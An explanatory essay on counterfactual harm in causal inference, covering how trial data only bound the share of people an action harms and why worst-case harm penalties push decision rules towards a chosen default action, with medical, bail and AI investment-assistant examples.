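# Default actions and the pull towards inaction in worst-case rules for avoiding harm

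## How harm is measured against a default, and why data leave it uncertain

Counterfactual harm measures how much worse off an action leaves people than a default action would have. The default may be doing nothing, current practice or an act that duty requires. The measure expresses the medical maxim "first, do no harm" as a number, and statisticians and computer scientists have proposed using it in rules for choosing treatments, policies and the actions of automated systems.

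Nobody experiences the outcomes of both an action and the default, so even a perfect experiment usually leaves the action's harm partly unknown. A cautious decision-maker may respond by assuming the largest harm that the evidence allows. The default's own harm is always zero, because it is measured against itself. Rules that follow this approach therefore favour the default, which is often to do nothing. Researchers in causal inference, decision theory and ethics disagree about whether this is prudent or a flaw in how harm is measured.

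### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so 80% survive here too.

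Someone who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues think that there is one. Everybody who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas some of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived if the doctor had left them alone. (They also write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, and cite no evidence for it. The ethical point does not depend on a poll of doctors.)

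The difference can be stated exactly using *potential outcomes*. Each patient has one for every action, whether or not the doctor takes it: Y(0) without treatment, Y(1) under treatment 1 and Y(2) under treatment 2. Each equals 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. A patient with Y(0) = 1 and Y(2) = 0 would survive without treatment but be killed by treatment 2. The doctor sees only one of the three outcomes for each patient. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why most of them settle for average effects (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*). An ideal randomised trial supplies the averages, which here are survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% under each treatment. Such outcome frequencies, one set for each action, are called *interventional data*.

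A *structural causal model* computes each variable by a fixed function of its direct causes and a background noise term. The noise values therefore determine every other variable, as well as what would have happened under another action. To find the outcome under that action, one sets the action directly, keeps the noise the same and recomputes the outcome.

Richens and colleagues build such a model for their example out of three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient lives without treatment if robust, under treatment 1 if robust or not resistant, and under treatment 2 if not allergic. The model reproduces the survival rates and also shows how many patients would live untreated but die on each treatment, which the rates alone leave open. No patient would live untreated but die on treatment 1, because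 robust patients survive either way. Half of the allergic patients are also robust, and this group, 10% of all patients, would live untreated but die on treatment 2.

That 10% depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of robustness, which is not part of the verbal description of the treatments. If only robust patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would kill 20% of all patients, each of whom would otherwise have lived. If only the other patients had it, the treatment would kill nobody who would have lived without it. Survival would be 80% in either case.

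### From a philosophical definition to a formula

The example relies on the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about what one can infer about an AI system's beliefs from what it does, starts from the same account. The phrase "if nobody had performed it" is vague because there are usually several things one could do instead. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the action with a stated default action, which the person asking the question has to supply.

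The account has a known problem with backup causes. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob was going to lose the clubs anyway, so by the bare definition Alice has not harmed him, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues reply by counting only some of the causal routes from act to outcome. If Eve's conduct is held at what it actually was (she stole nothing), Bob loses his clubs because of Alice's theft. They concede that the right routes depend on what one wants to know. A thief who takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2 seems to harm him, but someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not. The two cases have the same causal model, so the model alone cannot determine which routes to count. This difficulty does not arise in the treatment example, where one action leads to one outcome.

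Write a for the action taken, ā for the default, x for the context (a patient's medical history, say), y for the outcome that occurred, U for the utility of the person affected and M for the structural causal model. The harm that the action did, given how things turned out, is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. (For outcomes on a continuous scale an integral takes its place.) The first factor is the probability, according to M, that a person in context x who received a and ended with y would have ended with y′ under the default. The second is the utility that this person lost by it. The maximum with zero discards the cases in which the person gained, so a benefit to one patient never offsets the harm to another. To get the *expected harm* of an action before taking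 it, one averages h over the outcomes that the action may have, and writes the result E[h | a, x; M].

Suppose the default is no treatment, survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0. A patient who survives treatment 2 has lost nothing. A patient who dies on it had a 50% chance of being robust, so h is 0.5. Since 20% die, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies on treatment 1 was certainly not robust, so h is zero for every patient and so is the expected harm. With utilities of 0 and 1, the expected harm is therefore the share of patients who would live under the default and die under the action.

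When the action a is the default ā, the actual and imagined worlds contain the same action, context and noise, so they have the same outcome and the difference in utility is zero for every patient. This holds whatever functions and noise M has, so the default has zero expected harm in every model, as Richens and colleagues prove. They caution that this means only that no action is worse than itself, not that a default is harmless. For instance, "no treatment" scores zero in an example where half of the untreated patients die.

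The proof requires the default to be one definite action. Richens and colleagues remark that their definition extends easily to a default chosen at random, but the result then depends on whether the imagined draw is the same as the actual one. Suppose standard practice is to toss a fair coin between no treatment and treatment 2, and the comparison uses a second, independent toss. A quarter of the patients get treatment 2 when the second toss would have given them nothing, and 10% of these die because of the treatment. Another quarter get nothing when the second toss would have given them treatment 2, and 40% of these die although the treatment would have saved them. The expected harm of standard practice, measured against itself, is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125. If the coin falls the same way in both worlds, the harm is zero again.

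### Weighing harm against benefit

Expected benefit, E[b | a, x; M], has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged, so that it counts only gains. For any two numbers u and v, max{0, u − v} minus max{0, v − u} equals u − v, because one of the two terms is always zero. Averaging over everybody gives an identity that Richens and colleagues prove as their first theorem:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x; M] − E[h | a, x; M]

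Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. For both, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. M appears only on the right-hand side of the equation, so trial data determine the difference between benefit and harm but not the size of either. If one model that fits the data has more harm than another, it must also have more benefit by the same amount.

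It follows that someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm as such, and will accept any amount of it for an equal amount of benefit. To change the rate of exchange, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and maximise the expected value of a *harm-penalised utility*,

V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y; M)

in which λ, the *harm aversion*, is the extra weight on harm. Relative to the default, an action is then worth its expected benefit minus (1 + λ) times its expected harm. At λ = 0 a unit of harm cancels a unit of benefit, and at λ = 1 harm counts double. Treatment 1 keeps its value of 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 drops to 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive harm aversion breaks the tie. The values that people might use in practice are not small. In an illustration with drug doses Richens and colleagues try 10 and 100, on the ground that medicine requires a high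 ratio of expected benefit to harm.

Their second example shows how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice has $80 in the stock market and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. An AI assistant may scale her investment up or down (by a factor of up to 20), add a certain $10 to her return by a clever trade, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however risk-averse it is, and if it is risk-averse enough it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm multiplies the investment by 20 when its harm aversion, λ, is below about 12, and makes the clever trade when λ is above that. It never chooses the default at any value of λ. So even a strong aversion to harm does not produce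 inaction where the causal model is known and a harmless improvement is available.

### What a trial leaves open

Hardly anybody has the causal model. In *Counterfactual Harm*, a critique of a paper with nearly the same title, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain that a randomised trial with two arms provides the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but not how the outcomes under the two treatments are related within the same patient. More patients would not help, because each of them still enters only one arm.

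The two survival rates still limit how large or small the harm can be. Let p0 be the survival rate under the default and p1 the rate under the action. Let H be the share of people who would live under the default and die under the action. A share p0 live under the default, so p0 − H live either way. A share p1 live under the action, and subtracting those who live either way leaves p1 − p0 + H, the share the action saves. A share 1 − p1 die under the action, including the H who are harmed, so 1 − p1 − H die either way. The last three columns of the table use p0 = 0.5 and p1 = 0.8.

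| Group | Share | H = 0 | H = 0.1 | H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | p0 − H | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Live only under the action | p1 − p0 + H | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Live only under the default | H | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Die either way | 1 − p1 − H | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

No share can be negative. The first and last rows therefore require H to be at most p0 and at most 1 − p1, and the middle two require it to be at least p0 − p1 and at least 0:

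max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ H ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

These are the *Fréchet bounds* (or Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds). If an action lowers survival, the share of people it harms must be at least as large as the fall, which gives the lower limit. Everyone the action harms would live under the default and dies under the action, so the harmed cannot outnumber either the people who would live under the default or the people who die under the action. This gives the upper limit.

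For both treatments, the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The column for H = 0 is treatment 1 as Richens and colleagues model it, and the column for H = 0.1 is their treatment 2, yet a trial of either would report the same survival rates of 50% and 80%. The measure's main advantage was that it could distinguish two treatments with the same survival rates, but it cannot do so from trial data alone.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the bounds are as tight as the data permit, because every value between them fits even unlimited data. He also shows that the harmed share is knowable only in degenerate cases, where everyone has the same outcome under one of the two actions. For example, if a disease kills every untreated patient, no one can die who would have survived without treatment. Kallus's own example is a website whose click rate is 50% under both the old version and the new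 one. The change may have affected no one, or it may have reversed every user's choice about whether to click.

The ends of the interval are attainable only under extreme conditions, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes, but randomisation does nothing to tighten them. For treatment 2, the extreme is that the allergy strikes only people who would have recovered on their own. That would be odd biology, but the evidence against it has to come from outside the trial. The extremes are also coherent, because each column of the table can be produced by a structural causal model. The model's noise term places every patient in one of the four groups, with the shares in that column, and its function determines whether a patient in that group lives or dies under the action taken. More generally, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains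 that the same interventional distributions usually have infinitely many representations, and that choosing among them means choosing among the admissible counterfactual assumptions. For the simplest case, one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no effect, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) writes out a family of models that give the same results for every experiment but different counterfactuals. These models differ from one another in a single number, much as the columns of the table differ in H.

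The *model set* is the collection of all structural causal models that agree with the interventional data. These models can still disagree about counterfactuals, which are the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Interventions are the middle level and observations the lowest. A full account of the counterfactuals determines the result of every experiment, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sets out, but answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains. Koch and colleagues trace the same obstacle to the form of the utility function. Trial data fix the expected value of a utility over several potential outcomes only if it is additive, a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. No such sum can express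 harm, because harm depends on a combination of outcomes (the patient would have lived under the default action but died under the one taken). Sawant and Stensrud report that when outcomes have more than two grades, the bounds tend to be uninformative unless one adds assumptions that no experiment could test.

For people in this position, Richens and colleagues suggest, in an appendix on the limits of their method, replacing the unknown harm with its upper bound. This bound is the action's *worst-case harm*, the largest harm that any model in the set assigns to it. If an action still beats the default after a penalty of λ times its worst-case harm, it meets the required ratio of benefit to harm whichever model is true. But the penalty falls unevenly on the options. Each treatment has a worst-case harm of 0.2, including treatment 1, which actually harms nobody. The default has a worst-case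 harm of zero, because it has zero harm in every model. If λ is high enough, that difference outweighs a gain of 30 percentage points in survival.

Two human biases closely resemble this preference for the default. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that follows from not acting. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. The two biases favour different options when current practice is itself an intervention. If a hospital gives every patient treatment 2, for example, a doctor with status quo bias wants to keep giving it, while a doctor with omission bias wants to stop. A worst-case harm rule can favour either choice, depending on which action is named as the default. It favours the default because that is the only option whose harm nobody has to estimate, not because of any aversion to acting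 or to change.

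## When a worst-case harm rule refuses to act

A decision-maker who has worked out the worst-case harm of each action can use it in at least three ways. She can choose the action with the least worst-case harm, whatever its benefits (a *minimum-harm rule*). She can discard every action whose worst-case harm exceeds a limit and choose the action with the highest expected utility among the rest (a *harm cap*). Or she can subtract λ times the worst-case harm from each action's expected utility and choose the action with the highest result (a *harm penalty*). The default has zero harm under all three rules, but the rules differ greatly in how good an alternative must be for her to choose it over the default.

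### Minimising worst-case harm

Under the minimum-harm rule, the default always ranks first because it has zero harm and no action can have less. Another action can tie with the default only if it has zero harm in every model in the model set. This requires the action's worst possible outcome to be at least as good as the default's best, where "possible" means that the data give the outcome a probability above zero.

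The proof needs only one model, in which each person has a list with one outcome for each action. The entries are drawn independently, with the frequencies found in the trial, so the entry for the default carries no information about the entry for the action. This is a proper structural causal model in which the list is the noise term and the function returns the entry for the action taken. Richens and colleagues use the same construction in one of their proofs. A model built this way fits any interventional data, so the data can never rule it out.

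Now suppose that the default sometimes leads to y′, the action sometimes leads to y, and y′ is better than y. In the independent model, the share of people who would get y′ from the default and y from the action is the product of the two frequencies. The expected harm is therefore at least

P(Y(ā) = y′) × P(Y(a) = y) × [U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)]

All three factors are above zero, so the harm in this model is too. The worst-case harm is the largest harm in any model, so it is also above zero, and the action does not tie with the default. Conversely, if no outcome of the default is better than any outcome of the action, the action cannot leave anyone worse off in any model, so its worst-case harm is zero.

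When only survival matters, an action ties with the default only if nobody survives under the default or everybody survives under the action. Neither is true of the two treatments that raise survival from 50% to 80%. In the independent model, each harms 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients, so the minimum-harm rule rejects both. It would also reject a drug that raised survival from 50% to 99.9%, because in the independent model one patient in 2,000 would live without the drug and die on it. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who followed this rule could hardly practise medicine.

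### Capping worst-case harm

A harm cap of δ admits an action if its worst-case harm is at most δ. Let p0 again be the survival rate under the default and p1 the rate under the action. The worst-case harm is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, so the cap admits the action if either number is at most δ. If every alternative has a worst-case harm above δ, only the default remains. With the two treatments, this happens for any cap below 0.2. Any cap of 0.2 or more admits both treatments, and the decision-maker then has no reason to prefer one to the other, since they have the same survival rate and worst-case harm.

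The trouble with a cap is that it admits or rejects actions regardless of how large their benefits are. With δ = 0.1, if half of untreated patients survive, a treatment that raises survival to 89% fails the test, because it could kill up to 11% of patients. If only 10% of untreated patients survive, a treatment that raises survival to 11% passes, because it could kill at most the 10% who would have survived without it. A cap of zero reduces to the minimum-harm rule, with expected utility breaking ties.

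A cap on harm works differently when it applies to a whole population and the doctor can choose to treat only some of it. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) sets out a closely related problem, minimising the share of people who miss a treatment that would have helped them while limiting the share who receive one that harms them. Suppose a doctor may choose patients by lot, and gives one of the two treatments to half of them. The treatment can then kill at most 10% of all patients, so a cap of 0.1 allows it. Any cap above zero allows the doctor to treat some share of patients chosen this way. This is an odd way to follow "first, do no harm", because each treated patient runs the same risk as if everybody had been treated.

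Ben-Michael and colleagues also point out that a particular limit on harm leads to the same policy as a particular ratio between the weight on harm and the weight on benefit. The harm penalty sets that ratio directly.

### Subtracting a penalty for worst-case harm

Under a harm penalty, the default is worth p0 and the action is worth p1 − λ × min(p0, 1 − p1). The decision-maker should therefore act if

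p1 − p0 ≥ λ × min(p0, 1 − p1)

and at exact equality she is indifferent. Because the right-hand side contains the smaller of two numbers, the gain has to reach either λp0 or λ(1 − p1), whichever is easier. Rearranging the two conditions gives

p1 ≥ (1 + λ) × p0, or 1 − p1 ≤ (1 − p0) / (1 + λ)

The action must either multiply survival by at least 1 + λ or divide mortality by at least 1 + λ. Each of the two treatments multiplies survival by 1.6 (from 50% to 80%) and divides mortality by 2.5 (from 50% to 20%). The larger factor is 2.5, so the treatments pass if λ is at most 1.5. Above that, the rule rejects both and half of the patients die, although either treatment would raise survival by 30 percentage points.

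An agent that knew the causal model would decide differently. In Richens and colleagues' model, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. The table gives the value of each option with and without knowledge of the causal model.

| λ | No treatment | Treatment 1, model known | Treatment 2, model known | Either treatment, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
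| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The informed agent accepts treatment 1 at any λ, and would accept treatment 2 over no treatment up to λ = 3. So when somebody applying the worst-case rule at λ = 2 rejects treatment 2, her aversion to harm is not enough to explain the refusal, because with the same aversion and better knowledge she would have treated. At λ = 4 she would have rejected treatment 2 even with better knowledge. Refusing treatment 1 is always due to ignorance, however high λ is.

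The values of λ that Richens and colleagues tried for drug doses, 10 and 100, set a very high bar here. With untreated survival at 50%, a treatment would have to raise survival to about 95.5% at λ = 10, and to about 99.5% at λ = 100. (In the dose example they had a causal model and did not need to assume the worst.)

Their stock-market example shows the same effect with money instead of survival. The AI assistant in that example knew the causal model and never chose the default, which was to leave Alice's investment alone. Suppose instead that it knows only the distribution of returns under each option. The returns centre on $100 under the default and $110 under the clever trade, with the same spread. The worst model that fits both distributions pairs each unusually good return under one option with an equally unusual bad return under the other. In that model the clever trade has an expected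 harm of about $75, which outweighs the average gain of $10 once λ is above about 0.13. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900 with a worst-case harm of about $209, so it remains acceptable up to a λ of about 9.1, above which the assistant keeps the default.

Nobody who understood the clever trade would believe the worst model, because a trade that adds $10 to whatever the market returns does not turn a good year into a bad one. But seeing this requires knowing how the trade works, which cannot be inferred from the frequencies of returns alone.

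### The never-treat comparison

Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same condition in a different way. They study policies that decide whether to treat each type of patient, where harming a patient by treatment counts for more than failing to save one. A treatment adds u_g to the utility if it saves the patient and subtracts u_l if it kills a patient who would have lived. Every treatment also subtracts c. Setting u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and c = 0 matches the harm penalty.

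Let H again be the share of patients who would live untreated and die on the treatment. The share whom the treatment saves is p1 − p0 + H. The gain from treating is therefore

(p1 − p0 + H) − (1 + λ)H = p1 − p0 − λH

Because H is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with treating nobody. Leaving a patient untreated loses nothing in this comparison. The loss from treating is largest when H is at its upper limit, min(p0, 1 − p1). The best policy is therefore to treat exactly when p1 − p0 − λ × min(p0, 1 − p1) is at least zero, which is the harm-penalty rule.

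Their Corollary 3.2 splits the result into two cases. If p0 + p1 is below 1, the policy is to treat when p1 ≥ (u_l/u_g) × p0. Otherwise, it is to treat when p1 ≥ (u_g/u_l) × p0 + (u_l − u_g)/u_l. With the weights above, the first condition becomes p1 ≥ (1 + λ)p0, which is the requirement to multiply survival. The second becomes p1 ≥ (p0 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is the requirement to divide mortality, rearranged. The sum p0 + p1 determines only which of p0 and 1 − p1 is smaller. A cost of treatment would raise the threshold further in both cases.

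Ben-Michael and colleagues call this policy "overly cautious". They compare it with an *oracle*, an imaginary decision-maker who has the same weights but knows H for every type of patient. The oracle treats when p1 − p0 ≥ λH. As they note, the oracle's policy already favours inaction, because it requires a larger gain than someone who looked only at survival would. The worst-case policy requires a still larger gain, because it replaces H with its upper limit.

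They illustrate the gap with an invented population whose patients differ in one characteristic. The treatment improves nearly every patient's chance of a good outcome, and the weights are mild (u_g = 0.8 and u_l = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.25). Even so, the worst-case policy withholds treatment over a large part of that characteristic's range, including from many patients whom the oracle would treat.

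They attribute this to measuring the policy's losses relative to treating nobody. If a patient dies untreated when treatment would have saved her, her death adds nothing to the loss, because she would also have died under the comparison policy. The search for the worst case therefore covers every way treatment might go wrong but ignores the harm of withholding it. The *minimax regret* approach, which minimises a policy's largest shortfall from the oracle, has to count the harm from both treating and withholding treatment.

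Still, whether the policy is "overly" cautious depends on the true H. Suppose that treatment 2 gives an allergic reaction only to patients who would have recovered on their own. Then H is 0.2, the oracle also rejects the treatment above λ = 1.5, and the worst-case policy is exactly as cautious as the decision-maker's chosen weights require. The policy is too cautious in Ben-Michael and colleagues' sense only when the gain lies between λH and λ times the upper limit, and nobody can tell from the trial whether it does.

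The independent model, in which H is p0 × (1 − p1), gives some idea of how wide the gap may be. The worst-case harm is 1/max(p0, 1 − p1) times as large. If a treatment raises survival from 10% to 90%, p0 and 1 − p1 are both 0.1, so the factor is 10. The worst-case rule then rejects the treatment above λ = 8, whereas someone who believed in independence would accept it up to λ = 80.

In other cases the factor is close to 1. Koch and colleagues discuss a judge who must either release an arrested person or require cash bail. In their illustrative figures, 5/6 of those released are not rearrested before trial, against 6/7 of those on bail. If release is the default, bail brings a gain of 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. Its worst-case harm is 1/7, so the rule rejects bail once λ is above 1/6. Koch and colleagues assume independence, which lowers the harm only to 5/42 and moves the threshold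 to 1/5. A judge who counts harm double (λ = 1) would choose release on either assumption, and they find this reasonable given what bail can do to a person's liberty. The rule rejects bail here because the gain is so small, and H would have to be far below both harm figures to change the result.

### Why a larger trial does not help

The rule would still refuse to act however many patients the trial enrolled. The condition for acting uses only p0 and p1 from the trial, and the worked examples already treat both as known exactly. Even with unlimited data, H could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

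If chance made the treatment look worse than it is in a small trial, a larger trial will raise the estimate of p1, and the condition may then hold. A larger trial can equally well lower an estimate that was too high by chance. As the sample grows, the decision converges on what the condition implies for the true survival rates. If that decision is to reject the treatment, a larger trial makes rejection more certain.

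Ben-Michael and colleagues showed this limit in a simulation, where they knew who would be harmed because they had generated the patients themselves. They drew 1,000 random trials at each of several sizes, from 100 patients to 10,000, and computed how far a learned minimax regret policy fell short of the oracle. This policy is less cautious than the never-treat rule but is subject to the same uncertainty about H. When harm and benefit have equal weight (λ = 0), H drops out of the calculation, and in that case the shortfall kept falling as the trials grew. When the weights differed, the shortfall fell at first and then levelled off above zero, though in some of the most unequal cases it hardly changed.

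What could lift the refusal is information of another kind, such as an assumption about biology that removes some models from the model set.

### Cases in which the rule acts

The penalty rule does not always keep the default. If the action has the higher survival rate, there is always some λ above zero at which the rule accepts it. The largest such λ is the gain divided by the worst-case harm. How large that is depends less on the gain than one might expect, as five treatments that each raise survival by 20 percentage points show:

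| Survival under the default | Survival under the action | Worst-case harm | Largest λ at which the rule accepts the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0 | no limit |
| 5% | 25% | 0.05 | 4 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.05 | 4 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | no limit |

The first and last rows are the two exceptions from the tie proof, in which the upper limit on harm is zero and the penalty is zero for any λ.

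The more realistic rows next to these exceptions also leave little scope for harm. One is an experimental drug for a disease that kills 95% of patients, and the other is a very safe drug for a milder disease. The pull towards the default is strongest in the middle row, where many patients would live without the treatment and many die despite it. The 40% who die on the treatment could all be people it killed, since 40% of patients would have lived untreated. A decision-maker who counts harm even slightly more than one and a half times as heavily as benefit would therefore reject the treatment.

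Graded outcomes allow the same kind of exception. A guaranteed payment of $100 has zero worst-case harm if the default never pays more than $100. If the default sometimes pays $101, the guaranteed payment has some worst-case harm, but λ must be large for this harm to matter when such payments are rare or the excess is small.

### When treatment is the default

Nothing in these derivations depends on the default being inaction. Suppose that a hospital gives a drug to every patient, and that its decision rule takes this practice as the default. The action in need of justification is now withholding the drug. The people whom withholding harms are those who would live on the drug and die without it, and their share is at most min(p1, 1 − p0), where p1 is still survival with the drug. The hospital should stop giving the drug to a group of patients if

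p0 − p1 ≥ λ × min(p1, 1 − p0)

If survival is 50% with the drug and 80% without it, withholding the drug would raise survival by 30 points, with a worst-case harm of 0.2. When λ is above 1.5, the rule continues the drug. The figures are the same as in the earlier example, with treating and withholding swapped, and the rule now errs by treating too readily.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies compared with treating everybody (Corollary H.1). This result also requires swapping the weights, so that failing to save a patient counts for more than harming one (u_g = 1 + λ and u_l = 1). If the comparison changes to treating everybody but the heavier weight stays on harm from treatment, the pull disappears, and the policy treats whenever survival is at least as high with treatment as without. Under the definition Richens and colleagues use, the two changes always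 happen together, because "harm" means falling short of the default, whatever the default is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show a related result for *maximin* policies, which maximise the lowest expected utility that the data allow and are defined without a default. Such a policy is the same as the never-treat rule if every untreated patient counts as zero, whatever would have happened to her on treatment. It is the same as the always-treat rule if every treated patient counts as zero apart from the cost of treatment. Setting the zero point in either way in effect chooses a default, because one option then has a known value and only the other can turn out badly.

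The pull towards the default can also arise when choosing between two treatments. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rate, so switching from one to the other brings no gain, but the switch has a worst-case harm of 0.2. At any λ above zero, the rule therefore keeps whichever treatment the hospital already gives. Knowing the causal model would not change this. In the model of Richens and colleagues, 16% of patients would live on treatment 2 and die on treatment 1, and another 16% the reverse, so each treatment does harm when the other is the baseline. Their example began with a preference for treatment 1, which appears only if the default is no treatment.

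## The case for favouring the default, and whether it is a bias

A worst-case harm rule keeps the default because of how it measures harm. Many people would favour the default anyway, at least where it means leaving others alone, and they have moral reasons for doing so. Critics reply that this preference is a familiar error of judgement. The moral reasons support less caution than the rule requires. The psychological evidence of error is more relevant to the people who might use such a rule than to the rule itself.

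### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Richens and colleagues describe "first, do no harm" as the principle that a doctor's duty not to harm patients comes before the duty to benefit them. The principle is also the reason to prefer treatment 1, where the disease causes the deaths, to treatment 2, where the doctor causes them.

The same priority is common outside medicine. *Some Acts Really Harm* opens with the sporting phrase "no harm, no foul" and John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power against a person only to prevent harm to others. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* counts harm as essential to the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) attributes to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin the view that, other things being equal, our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit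 them.

The priority given to the default rests on an idea about responsibility. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, describes a boulder that breaks loose and injures someone. A park ranger who could have stopped the boulder but didn't has allowed the harm, but the boulder did it. If she had earlier moved a dead tree that was blocking the boulder's path, she would have enabled the harm, but still not done it. A doctor who withholds a treatment is like the ranger who fails to stop the boulder, and the disease is like the boulder. The doctor did not start the misfortune, though she may still bear a good deal of responsibility for it.

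However, the philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Hanna quotes, argues that the victim of a boulder suffers the same harm whether it fell by itself or somebody pushed it, and that the agent's intentions affect only how much blame the agent deserves. Patients could say something similar. Before anybody knows who is robust or allergic, a patient choosing for herself has an 80% chance of surviving on either treatment, and no obvious reason to prefer the first. If treatment 1 is still the better choice, that is because of what the doctor will have done, which the patient may not care about.

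Immerman claims only that harming is worse than failing to benefit when other things are equal. In his example, Caroline accidentally steps on a stranger's foot and hurts him slightly, while David walks past a drowning child because he does not care. David's conduct is far worse, even though Caroline has done harm and he has only failed to benefit the child. A doctor who agrees with Immerman can use λ to give harm some extra weight, but she cannot accept the minimum-harm rule, which gives benefits no weight.

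The priority also concerns harm that an action does, and it does not require a doctor to assume the largest harm that the data allow. Assuming this requires a further premise, such as that she must be able to guarantee an acceptable ratio of benefit to harm before she treats anybody. Richens and colleagues point out that using the upper bound gives this guarantee, and medicine does place the burden of proof on a new drug rather than on doing without it. But a good trial that shows a higher survival rate can meet the usual burden. Under the upper bound, the drug must pass even on the worst assumption about whom it kills, so a drug that harms nobody can fail.

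### Harm compared with what?

Favouring a default requires naming one, and critics may suspect that the choice is arbitrary. Richens and colleagues answer that every question about harm already contains an implicit comparison. "Was the treatment effective?" means effective compared with a placebo or another drug, and the context usually shows which. They treat "Was the action harmful?" the same way, so the person asking has to name a default, just as a statistician has to name a control group before measuring a treatment effect. They consider the freedom to choose the comparison a strength of the definition.

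Richens and colleagues give two cases in which a patient dies untreated. In the first, clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor fails to give it. The natural default is treatment 1, so doing nothing counts as harm. In their causal model, 30% of patients would live on treatment 1 and die without it, which makes the expected harm 0.3. In the second, a bystander with no duty of care walks past. The natural default is no treatment, so the bystander's harm is zero, although they add that the failure to help may still be reprehensible. Both people do nothing and both patients die, so the difference in harm comes entirely from what each person had a duty to do.

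The problem with this reply is that almost any act is harmful compared with something. In Immerman's examples, a gift of $100 harms the recipient compared with a gift of $200, and a gruesome murder benefits the victim compared with a more gruesome one. If harm is always relative to a comparison, "do no harm" forbids nothing until someone chooses the comparison. For the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the context of the conversation determines it. Immerman objects that what we ought to do can hardly depend on the conversation we are having, and *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that moral theorists may keep classing some acts as harmful without qualification.

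Leaving the default open also has odd results. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a definition that, as Richens and colleagues explain it, compares a person's outcome with the best they would have had under any alternative. On this definition treatment 1 is harmful, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that people normally call a drug *less effective* for such patients, and would call it harmful only if the patients would have done better with no treatment. This seems right about how people talk about drugs, and it is a good reason to want some fixed default, though not any particular one.

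### The investment assistant

Duties are not the only reason to favour a default. In the stock-market example of Richens and colleagues, measuring harm against what Alice had already chosen to do keeps an AI assistant from spoiling her plans out of caution.

| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply it by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
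| Make the clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel it | $80 | $0 | $51 |

The clever trade has no harm because it adds $10 to whatever Alice would have had. Multiplying the investment does harm only when the return would have been negative, which happens about 16% of the time. Cancelling does harm whenever the market would have returned more than $80, which is more often than not. (In their appendix, Richens and colleagues have about $31 for cancelling, owing to a sign error, but the assistant's choices are the same with either figure.)

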